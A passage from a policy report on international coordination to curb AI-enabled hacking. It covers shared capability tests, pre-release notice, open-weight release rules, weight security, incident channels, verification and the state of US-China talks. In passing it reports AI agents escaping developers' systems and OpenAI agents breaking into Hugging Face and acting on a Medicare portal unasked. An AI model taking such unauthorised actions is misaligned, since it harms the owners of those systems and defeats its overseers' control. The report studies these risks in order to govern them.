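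*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators) need not slow a company much. The other two, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a wider effort to pace the frontier, are meant to slow companies down. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

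Limits on pace are also much harder to verify abroad than at home. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count those missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering routine questions.

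## What international coordination would need to cover

A limit on a model's hacking ability is easier to check across borders than a limit on the pace of AI development, because anyone with a copy of a released model can test it. But governments want to know what a model can do before its release, and only the developer's home state can order a test or delay the release. International coordination would therefore consist mostly of home states ordering tests and delays that also protect people abroad.

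The gaps between national rules suggest several requirements for international coordination. Governments need a common threshold for dangerous capabilities because a developer in Beijing cannot apply a secret American benchmark. Because nobody can recall a published model, they also need notice and testing before release, and a rule on open weights. Models can be stolen before release, and AI agents can escape from a company's computers, so governments need developers to secure their weights and report incidents. Countries without AI developers need warnings and patches because they run the same vulnerable software as everyone else. The arrangement also needs verification, because rivals will not trust each other's claims, and a policy towards states that do not join.

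| Requirement | Who gives what to whom | What it would prevent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold and test | Government testers share task designs, scoring rules and results | Two governments rating the same model differently | A good hacking test reveals offensive methods |
| Notice and testing before release | The developer gives its home state the model; the home state tells other governments the result and release date | Attackers and defenders getting a dangerous model on the same day | A state may refuse foreign testers access to a strategic model |
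| Rule for open-weight release | The home state tells other governments when it will allow publication and hears their objections | Irreversible release before patches exist | Delay costs the home state's own companies |
| Security of weights | Auditors tell other governments how well a developer protects its models | Theft that leaves defenders no warning | Governments that would set the standard also spy on each other |
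| Incident alerts | Developers report escapes, thefts and misuse to the home state, which warns affected countries | Victims learning of a breach months later | Whoever reports bears the embarrassment and legal risk |
| Early warning and patches | Testers send flaws to software maintainers, who send fixes to users everywhere | Attacks on countries that the developer's partners overlook | Anyone who learns of a flaw early can exploit it |
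| Verification | States give each other compute records, access for inspectors or test results | Developers hiding a model or understating its ability | Each method misses something |
| Treatment of outsiders | Members offer chips, customers or early access to those who join | Developers gaining by staying out | The most important outsiders can manage without the rewards |

### A test that rivals can share

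A threshold means little until testers agree on how to run the test. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least half of a set of exploit-building tasks. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 23% in five attempts, 40% in ten and 92% in fifty. The same model could therefore fall well below a capability threshold in a laboratory that allowed ten attempts and far above it in one that allowed fifty. Testers have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools the model can use, how much text it may process and whether its safeguards are off.

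Some governments have begun working on such details. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by official bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The participants concentrated on methods rather than scores because such testing was new. The UK led the cybersecurity strand, which examined variations in prompts and bugs in the virtual machines, either of which could alter a score even if the model stayed the same. In another strand, on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the tests and the other participants checked the results in their own languages. The report on that strand identifies the models only by letters, so testers can evidently cooperate without naming a model or agreeing on a threshold. Neither the United States nor China took part. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* notes that AI auditing companies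 want a globally recognised benchmark, which does not yet exist.

A realistic hacking test can help attackers, because anyone who sees a task built on an unpatched flaw can use that flaw in an attack. If the task uses an old flaw instead, the model may have memorised the solution.

Governments could limit leaks of test material by dividing the tasks into three groups. Developers would get public practice tasks that show roughly whether a model is near the threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Government testers would share harder tasks built from recently patched flaws and replace them often. Each government would keep its most sensitive tasks to itself and report only whether the model passed.

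Two governments that refuse to share their test tasks could still compare results by testing a model they both have. American and Chinese testers can each download GLM-5.3 and run their own secret tests on it. The two governments could then set the threshold at a clear improvement over GLM-5.3, and each would report whether a new model meets it. They would have to agree on which skills to cover, since a new model could beat GLM-5.3 at building exploits and still do worse on long attacks.

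### Access to an unreleased model

A notice to other governments need only state the test result, the planned release date, the kinds of software at risk and whether the developer will publish the weights. A home state could send all of this without giving foreigners access to the model, but the recipients would have to trust the test result.

They would prefer to run their own tests, and the home state may well refuse. A model that can find zero-days is useful to its intelligence services, and a foreign tester who learns how good the model is also learns something about them. China's draft export controls would restrict the weights of its largest models, and American officials have not made clear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. There are several possible compromises:

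- **Foreign testers receive a copy of the weights.** They can test the model thoroughly, but they can also keep it or use it.
- **They work in a secure room in the home state.** They cannot take the model away, but their hosts can watch what they try and learn their methods.
- **They send tasks for the home state's testers to run.** They never touch the model, but the home state sees the tasks and could pass them to its developers.
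- **They receive only a result.** Neither side reveals much, but a home state that wants to help its developer can report a low score.

Giving foreign testers access before release is easier to justify for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer plans to give everyone the weights within weeks anyway. Those weeks could still be valuable to an intelligence agency that wants to use the model before its targets have patched their systems, so the home state might give foreign testers access only after warning the maintainers of important software.

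Private evaluators might be more welcome than another country's officials. Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the private sector can do much of the checking of safety claims. But he is writing about American regulation, and a private firm would still be subject to its own government's laws, so Beijing might see little difference between an American company and an American agency.

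Developers could also give notice earlier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that they notify their government before a large training run, reasoning that officials often learn of an ability only after training, or even after release. Under his proposal, developers might eventually also have to submit a risk assessment and get approval for the run, as companies already do for rocket launches. But nobody can measure a model's hacking ability before the model is trained, so officials would have to choose which runs to examine by how much computing power they use.

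### When the weights can go out

Governments need to agree on what must happen before an open-weight model that tests above the threshold is published. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls a permanent block on such models unworkable, because China's large home market would sustain its developers whatever Washington did. The article also warns that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access and cause chaos when the models were finally released. It describes an evaluation period followed by staggered release to trusted institutions as a good start.

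How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose that, once patches are available, half of the machines still exposed install them every 30 days. After *t* days, the protected share is

1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

That gives 28% after two weeks, 50% after 30 days and 88% after 90 days. On this assumption, a delay as short as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 would protect little more than a quarter of machines, even if every patch were ready on the first day. Real rates vary widely, since browsers usually update themselves within days while a hospital may run an old scanner for years.

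Governments also need a rule for ending the delay. They could set a fixed period and extend it only if testers can name important flaws that still lack patches. If an equally capable model is already public elsewhere, further delay does little good. A developer could also offer a version that is less capable of hacking, which testers would have to examine as a new model.

The commercial obstacle is greatest when only some countries apply the rule. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that China applied to all its developers would cover most of the danger without putting any of them at a disadvantage to their main domestic rivals.

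### Thefts, escapes and patches

Delaying a release protects nobody if someone steals the model in the meantime. The American research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company would need SL4 or SL5 to keep out a state. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible the Chinese government is already stealing American weights, which would give it more access to the models than the US government has.

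The United States and China would have little reason to trust each other's promises not to steal AI models. They could still agree on a minimum level of protection against theft by criminals, because a gang with a stolen model could attack hospitals in either country. Auditors would report which level of protection a developer meets but keep the details private, since a description of the defences would help a thief.

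When protection fails, the governments of affected countries need a confidential warning within days, though a company can reasonably take longer to investigate before it publishes a report. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic detected a largely automated espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and disclosed it publicly in November. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia what its agent had done on the Medicare portal.

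The agreement would have to define "incident" carefully. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the EU AI Act's definition can miss an AI incident that causes no physical damage. The European Commission has partly closed this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. An international definition should clearly cover an AI agent that enters someone else's computers, even if it causes no damage.

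Companies still have reasons not to report failures. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du observe that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but the company that reports it is left worse off and may show attackers where it is weak. Confidential channels would reduce that problem. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for governments to share information securely about what models can do and the risks they pose. A government could also promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company, though it would then give up a possible prosecution.

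Whoever finds a flaw in ordinary software should tell the program's maintainer first, wherever that maintainer is, and other governments should get the details only when a patch is ready. The patch then has to reach every country at the same time, because skilled attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and use it against countries that don't have the patch yet.

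This order does not remove all distrust. Chinese technology companies must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so an American tester who warns a Chinese maintainer is in effect warning the Chinese government. Chinese testers may have similar suspicions about American companies and the NSA. A tester can at least delay the warning until the maintainer is ready to start on a patch, which shortens the time officials know about an unpatched flaw.

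Foreign testers are likely to examine Windows or Chrome, but not the software that runs one country's tax office. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer negotiate guaranteed access to the best models, which would let them search such software for flaws themselves. These countries would also need people to fix the flaws they find.

### What each kind of verification misses

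*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with several possible agreements. It concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative new inventions. Existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others would need heavy investment in monitoring equipment.

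**Compute records** show which chips a company has and how heavily it uses them. Belfield describes checking these records by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be running undeclared training, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If a company hides a training run on 750 of its 10,000 registered chips, 20 random challenges have about a 79% chance of reaching at least one of the 750, and 40 have about a 96% chance. *Article VII*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would also allow limits on chips' speed or memory bandwidth, to distinguish the permitted use of models from prohibited training.

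None of this detects smuggled chips that are not on the register. Compute records are also poor evidence of hacking ability, because a developer can make a finished model better at hacking with far less computing power than its original training took.

**Inspections** can provide some of the information missing from the records. Inspectors can check chips for tampering, compare a data centre's logs with its reports and ask staff what they are working on. They will miss a site that the company never declared. They may also see trade or military secrets, which is a serious obstacle when the countries involved are rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for strict limits on AI development, acknowledges that its proposed verification measures could leak sensitive information.

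**Tests of the released model** measure hacking ability directly and can expose a home state that reported a falsely low score. But they come too late to prevent the release, and they miss every model that a company or intelligence agency keeps to itself. A higher score after release does not prove that anyone lied, since outside testers may have found a better way to use the model.

Governments could link the tests done before and after a model's release with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights. The developer would send the fingerprint with its notice and let other governments see it. After publication, anyone could recompute the code and check that the developer had released the same file the home state tested. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the model and cost almost nothing, but it could not show whether the home state's test was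 honest.

### States and developers that stay out

Different rewards will appeal to different countries. Belfield would offer chips. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr in which countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would instead make access to their combined markets depend on pre-release tests and independent audits. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal published in Lawfare, the United States and its allies would regulate their own developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

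Market access is a strong incentive for a company that sells a closed model, but a weaker one for a developer that gives its weights away, particularly if that developer earns most of its money at home.

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI policy avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. An international arrangement would disadvantage its members in this way if they waited for patches while an outsider published first and took their customers. The members could respond by denying the outsider chips or early access to their own models.

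Members should not withhold patches or urgent warnings about attacks in progress from outside countries. Hackers often use other people's machines to reach their real target, so unpatched servers in an outside country would also endanger members.

### Three institutional designs

Belfield's design borrows from nuclear regulation. An International AI Agency would check that each state regulates its frontier developers properly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear programmes. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only certified states to import advanced chips. It would start by giving each chip a unique number and registering its owner, then add random audits and eventually monitoring features built into the chips. The concentrated supply chain helps make this practical. Belfield reports that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each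 of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between six and 59 manufacturers.

The design fits cyber capabilities less well. Belfield treats 10^26 operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, and even the largest Chinese models probably fall below it. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. Governments could lower the threshold to 10^25, but they would then have to examine many more harmless models.

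Chip access would give China a reason to cooperate, because its developers are short of computing power. But Washington would have to offer chips it now withholds to protect its lead, and the offer would become less attractive as Huawei's production improved. The offer would work better on France or South Korea, though their developers are not the ones that worry American officials most. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that also starts from a compute threshold but gives an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. That would settle who can stop a dangerous model, but the United States and China would have to accept orders from an international body about one of their most valuable technologies.

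In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If both claims are right, neither country needs a large reward for joining, and each mainly needs proof that the other is complying. Constraints on development could also apply to models that companies use only internally, which tests of released models miss.

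Governments have less shared interest in restraining AI hacking than in preventing AI from escaping human control. Two rival governments would both lose if AI escaped control, but either could gain an advantage by secretly keeping a strong hacking model while the other did not. Mutual restraint is rational only if audits can detect such a model, which is the kind security agencies would try hardest to hide.

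Zhang and Du propose much narrower cooperation between the United States and China, to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. The United States would not have to trust China, share frontier models or slow its own development. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, similarly argue that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both countries before their September talks to share their concerns about losing control of AI models, without expecting a treaty.

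An arrangement for two governments to warn each other of AI cyber incidents could start soonest, because both want to stop the incidents and each can act on a warning without trusting the sender's motives. If Beijing reports that an AI agent is attacking a widely used program, American technicians can check for themselves. The main weakness is that neither government can tell when the other has withheld a warning. Notice of a new model is harder to obtain, since the developer's home government may be proud of the model and want it released quickly.

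### A worked example

Suppose countries A, B and C belong to an arrangement with all eight parts. A and B have frontier developers, but C does not. A developer in A is two weeks away from its planned release of a model's weights when its own tests show that the model exceeds the threshold. The dates below are illustrative.

1. **Day 0.** The developer stops the release, limits access to the weights and tells A's testing body. It also sends the file's fingerprint.
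2. **Day 10.** A's testers confirm the result. A tells B and C what kind of attacks the model can carry out and passes on the fingerprint. B sends some tasks of its own, which A's testers run while observers from B watch.
3. **Days 10 to 40.** A's testers and the developer use the model to search widely used software for flaws. They report these directly to the maintainers, many of whom are in B. On day 40 the maintainers publish patches everywhere, and C's cybersecurity agency tells hospitals and ministries to install them.
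4. **Day 90.** A's government decides on release after hearing from B and C. They can object, but only A has legal power over the developer. A may allow publication, require a version with weaker hacking skills or let the company offer the model only through its own servers.
5. **After publication.** Testers in B download the weights, check the fingerprint and repeat the test.

If half of the machines still exposed install the patches every 30 days, just over two-thirds are safe by day 90. Another 30 days would raise that to 84%. C might ask for the extra 30 days because its hospitals patch slowly, while A's developer would want to publish before a competitor did.

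Now suppose A is outside the arrangement. The developer may tell its own government, but nobody abroad hears about the result, and the weights come out on day 14 as planned. Only A could have delayed publication, and even A cannot undo it afterwards. Testers in B download the weights at the same time as attackers. If they need a week, about as long as UK AISI and CAISI took to report on Kimi K3, they confirm the danger on day 21. Maintainers and testers in B then need the same 30 days to find and fix flaws, so patches arrive on day 51, when attackers have had the model for 37 days. The share of safe machines passes two-thirds around day 101, almost three months after release.

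B may be better prepared than this if one of its own models reached the same ability earlier and its maintainers used the time since then to fix flaws. The developer may also give some warning by accident, as Moonshot did when it launched Kimi K3 as a service up to 11 days before the weights were due. But 11 days is too short for most patching, and the next developer could publish the weights at launch.

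### The minimum that would help and what full coverage requires

Most of the benefit in the example comes from searching for flaws before release and sending patches to everyone. A minimum arrangement between the United States and China could therefore require each country to notify the other at least 40 days before one of its developers publishes a model clearly better at hacking than an agreed public model. Its testers would use those days to look for flaws and warn the maintainers. Both countries would also keep a channel open for incident alerts and let patches pass freely to all countries.

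Neither country would have to admit foreign testers, open its data centres or sell chips. Even if the developer in the example published on day 40, as soon as the patches came out, attackers would lose the 37 days they had with the model before defenders had patches. Each government would still have to make its own developers wait. The American framework cannot do this because it is voluntary, and China's draft export controls were not designed to do it. A government could also defeat the arrangement by lying about a test result, at least until foreign testers examined the published weights.

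Full coverage would also require a way for foreign testers to confirm results before release, and an authority with the power to stop a publication that the home state wanted to allow. Auditors would have to examine the security of every frontier developer and find models that companies or intelligence agencies never release. Every state with capable developers would have to join, and the number of such states will grow as training gets cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching the largest Chinese models in three years will take only about 4% of the computing power they required, which companies in many more countries could afford.

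## What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They announced both at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Neither government has publicly promised to delay a model that is dangerously good at hacking, or to tell the other that one is coming.

### The September texts

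The White House published its text on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are three sentences each and almost identical. The two countries will hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

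The American and Chinese texts differ in two places. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

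Both governments called it the "next" exchange because they had already held one. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. It helps that they meet regularly and have the authority to make deals, but the arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on a trade relationship in which each side regularly penalises the other's technology companies.

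Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The published texts neither limit incidents to those that threaten national security nor define the term. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

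The definition of an incident affects which hacking risks the channel would cover. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese power company, almost anyone would call it an incident, and Beijing would want to know quickly that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, points out that it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that a break-in was accidental. But if a Chinese company planned to publish the weights of a model that could take over browsers, nothing would have gone wrong yet, so on an ordinary reading the channel would not cover the release until someone had misused the model. By then, defenders would have lost their time to prepare.

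The channel also connects only governments, so the US government could pass on just what an American developer had told it. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

### What officials said in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September texts. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

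This is the closest either government has come to discussing pre-release tests, but exchanging practices is much less than exchanging results. An American official could explain how many attempts testers give a model at each task without revealing that a particular model had passed. That would still be a step towards a common test. However, Bessent was describing what he expected, and Beijing does not seem to have made a matching statement.

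Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or testing.

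The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding might cover a military cyberattack if the two sides counted one as a major military action, but it would not cover criminals or a developer that publishes a model.

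Trump was vaguer but more ambitious. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

In the CNBC interview Bessent also claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. He is wrong about the source of attacks, since Anthropic found spies using Claude in 2025 and TeamT5 found hackers using Claude Code in Taiwan. The mistake could affect the channel, because an official who believes attacks come only from Chinese models will expect to receive warnings and may not prepare to send any.

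### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

| Subject | Strongest public basis | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | Both governments' September texts | One meeting, before the summit |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September texts | None |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech of 10 November | None |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | None |
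| Joint "moderate regulations" | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen | None |

The second meeting may have taken place on 27 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, gives that date and says both sides had confirmed it. It also says officials were settling the agenda and participants through the channels used for trade talks. No other report seems to give a date, and neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that the meeting happened. According to the newspaper, the two sides agreed in September only to meet again within the fourth quarter, in which case a December meeting would still be on time.

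There is no public sign that anyone has used the channel or that it is operational. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The lack of reported alerts is weak evidence that the channel is unused, because governments would probably keep a real alert secret. CrowdStrike's October report on Vapor Panda is a poor test of the channel, because Washington could hardly expect Beijing's help against a group it suspects of spying for Beijing.

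The two countries' new Board of Trade suggests how long the AI channel might take to set up. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create the board, and it formally began operating in late September. It first met on 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its farm group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). It therefore took about six months to get from the agreement to detailed talks, on a subject where both sides know what they want. At the same pace, the AI channel would be ready for detailed talks around March 2027. That is not late by diplomatic standards, but six months is also about how long a Chinese developer needs to match an American model's hacking ability.

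Trade disputes could slow progress further. New American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead allows him to approve talks, but that an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

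The written agenda still does not cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is the subject most relevant to hacking. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggests that China and the United States discuss this next. They could do so without settling their dispute over chips, since each would impose the requirement on its own companies.

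### The testing network

The main group of government testers began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

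The network ran the joint exercise on AI agents in which the UK led the cybersecurity tests. The participants did not set a threshold. The United States belongs to the network but did not take part.

Membership does not give a government the right to see another member's unreleased models. A tester in Kenya or Japan depends on the developer's consent or on what American and British colleagues are willing to share. All members get access to a Chinese open-weight model at the same time as the public, when it becomes available for download. Cooperation saves time after release. Other countries could, for example, read the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 instead of repeating the work.

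China has had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since 2025. The network could invite it to compare methods on a public model such as GLM-5.3. Each side would still worry about teaching the other's testers how to get the most out of a model's hacking skills.

### Human control and the United Nations

In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to remain under human control. Xi in Shenzhen and Bessent in New York used much the same phrase, so governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can evidently accept it.

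The principle of human control applies well to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to. It applies much less well to a criminal who downloads Kimi K3 and directs it at a hospital, because the criminal is in full control of the model. A government could therefore sincerely support human control and still let its developers publish such models.

The United Nations has created two bodies that include more countries but have less to do with testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence and is not supposed to prescribe policy. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI. They could help a country without its own testers understand the risk, but neither can require a developer to submit a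 model or a government to share a result.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Stan reports that a year later he welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". US opposition rules out any design in which an international agency can stop a release, at least under this administration. Each government could still order its own developers to wait and then tell the others.

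### The Seoul commitments

Companies have made international promises too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise was voluntary and applied to both open-weight and closed releases.

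Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. It also joined a set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. But when METR counted the developers with published safety policies in 2025, after the Paris deadline, none were Chinese.

Z.ai later delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work. This was closer to what it had promised in Seoul, but the model it then published was still very good at building exploits. Z.ai has not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the release broke its promise.

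Eight months after Z.ai signed the safety commitments in Seoul, the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to its safety record. A Chinese developer considering a similar promise today has little reason to expect anything in return.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to control the spread of hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls through its own export licences. In December 2013 its 41 members added systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. Their main concern was companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

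The members had trouble separating attack tools from defensive work. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. The department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, a delay at least 14 times as long as the lag AISI measured between open-weight and leading models.

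Some important countries, including China and Israel, never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. Israel says it follows the arrangement's lists, but its own officials decide which customers to approve. They licensed the Israeli company NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

Vendors could also move to another country. The Israeli entrepreneur Tal Dilian built up a surveillance business in Cyprus, and after Cypriot police began investigating it in 2019, his company Intellexa operated from Greece. Greece belongs to both Wassenaar and the EU, while Cyprus is not a Wassenaar member but has to apply the EU's version of the Wassenaar list. Even with a shared list, companies could look for the most accommodating licensing office. Export rules were only one reason to move, along with taxes, staff and police attention.

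A frontier AI developer is harder to relocate than a spyware company because it needs large data centres. But once it has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another country in hours. Some AI companies can also relocate, as Manus did from China to Singapore.

Wassenaar has the same gap as China's draft export rules. Its lists do not cover software in the public domain, so a company needs a licence to sell an attack platform to one foreign customer but not to publish the code for everyone. The intrusion-software entry would probably not cover a general-purpose model in any case, because such a model is not specially designed for hacking.

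### The 2015 norms for states in cyberspace

The United Nations took much longer to agree on how governments themselves should behave online. Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998. A group of government experts began work in 2004 and failed to agree on a report. In 2015, a later group with experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, settled on 11 voluntary norms. Several would help with AI-enabled hacking if states followed them:

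- A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.
- It should not damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations.
- It should respond to reasonable requests for help when an attack comes from its territory.
- It should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and share remedies.

The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms come with no inspectors or penalties, so Ukraine could complain that Russia had broken one but could not use the UN process to prove it or punish anyone. The next expert group, in 2017, ended without agreement.

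The norms still gave governments an agreed standard to cite when they blamed another state for an attack, and the UN kept building on them. In May 2024 it opened a directory of official contacts whom countries can call during a cyber incident. The directory could resolve one open question about the US-China channel, whom to call, but it came nine years after the norms.

Governments could move faster on AI because they can reuse these definitions and contacts. But the norms only covered how states themselves behave, whereas under a rule on releases states would have to restrain their own companies, which is probably harder to agree on.

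### Existing arrangements against the eight requirements

The table counts written commitments and work already done, but not what officials have said they expect, so it excludes Bessent's speech on testing. "Covered" means that the participants have agreed to everything the requirement involves, and "partly" means that they have agreed to or done some of it. No arrangement fully covers any of the eight requirements, and none requires governments to tell each other before a developer publishes dangerous weights. Wassenaar and the UN norms are older than these models, so their ratings show how much of each requirement they would meet if governments applied them to AI.

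| Requirement | US-China track | Testing network | UN AI bodies | Seoul commitments | Wassenaar controls | UN cyber norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold and test | Absent | Partly: shared methods | Absent | Partly: each company sets its own threshold | Partly: shared definition, no test | Absent |
| Notice and testing before release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: companies assess their own models | Absent | Absent |
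| Rule for open-weight release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security of weights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: companies promise safeguards | Absent | Absent |
| Incident alerts | Partly: channel agreed, incident undefined | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: help on request, list of contacts |
| Early warning and patches | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: disclosure exempt from licences | Partly: states encourage reporting |
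| Verification | Absent | Partly: members check each other's tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Treatment of outsiders | Absent | Absent | Partly: open to all states, no rewards | Absent | Partly: outsiders can adopt the lists | Partly: addressed to all states, no penalties |
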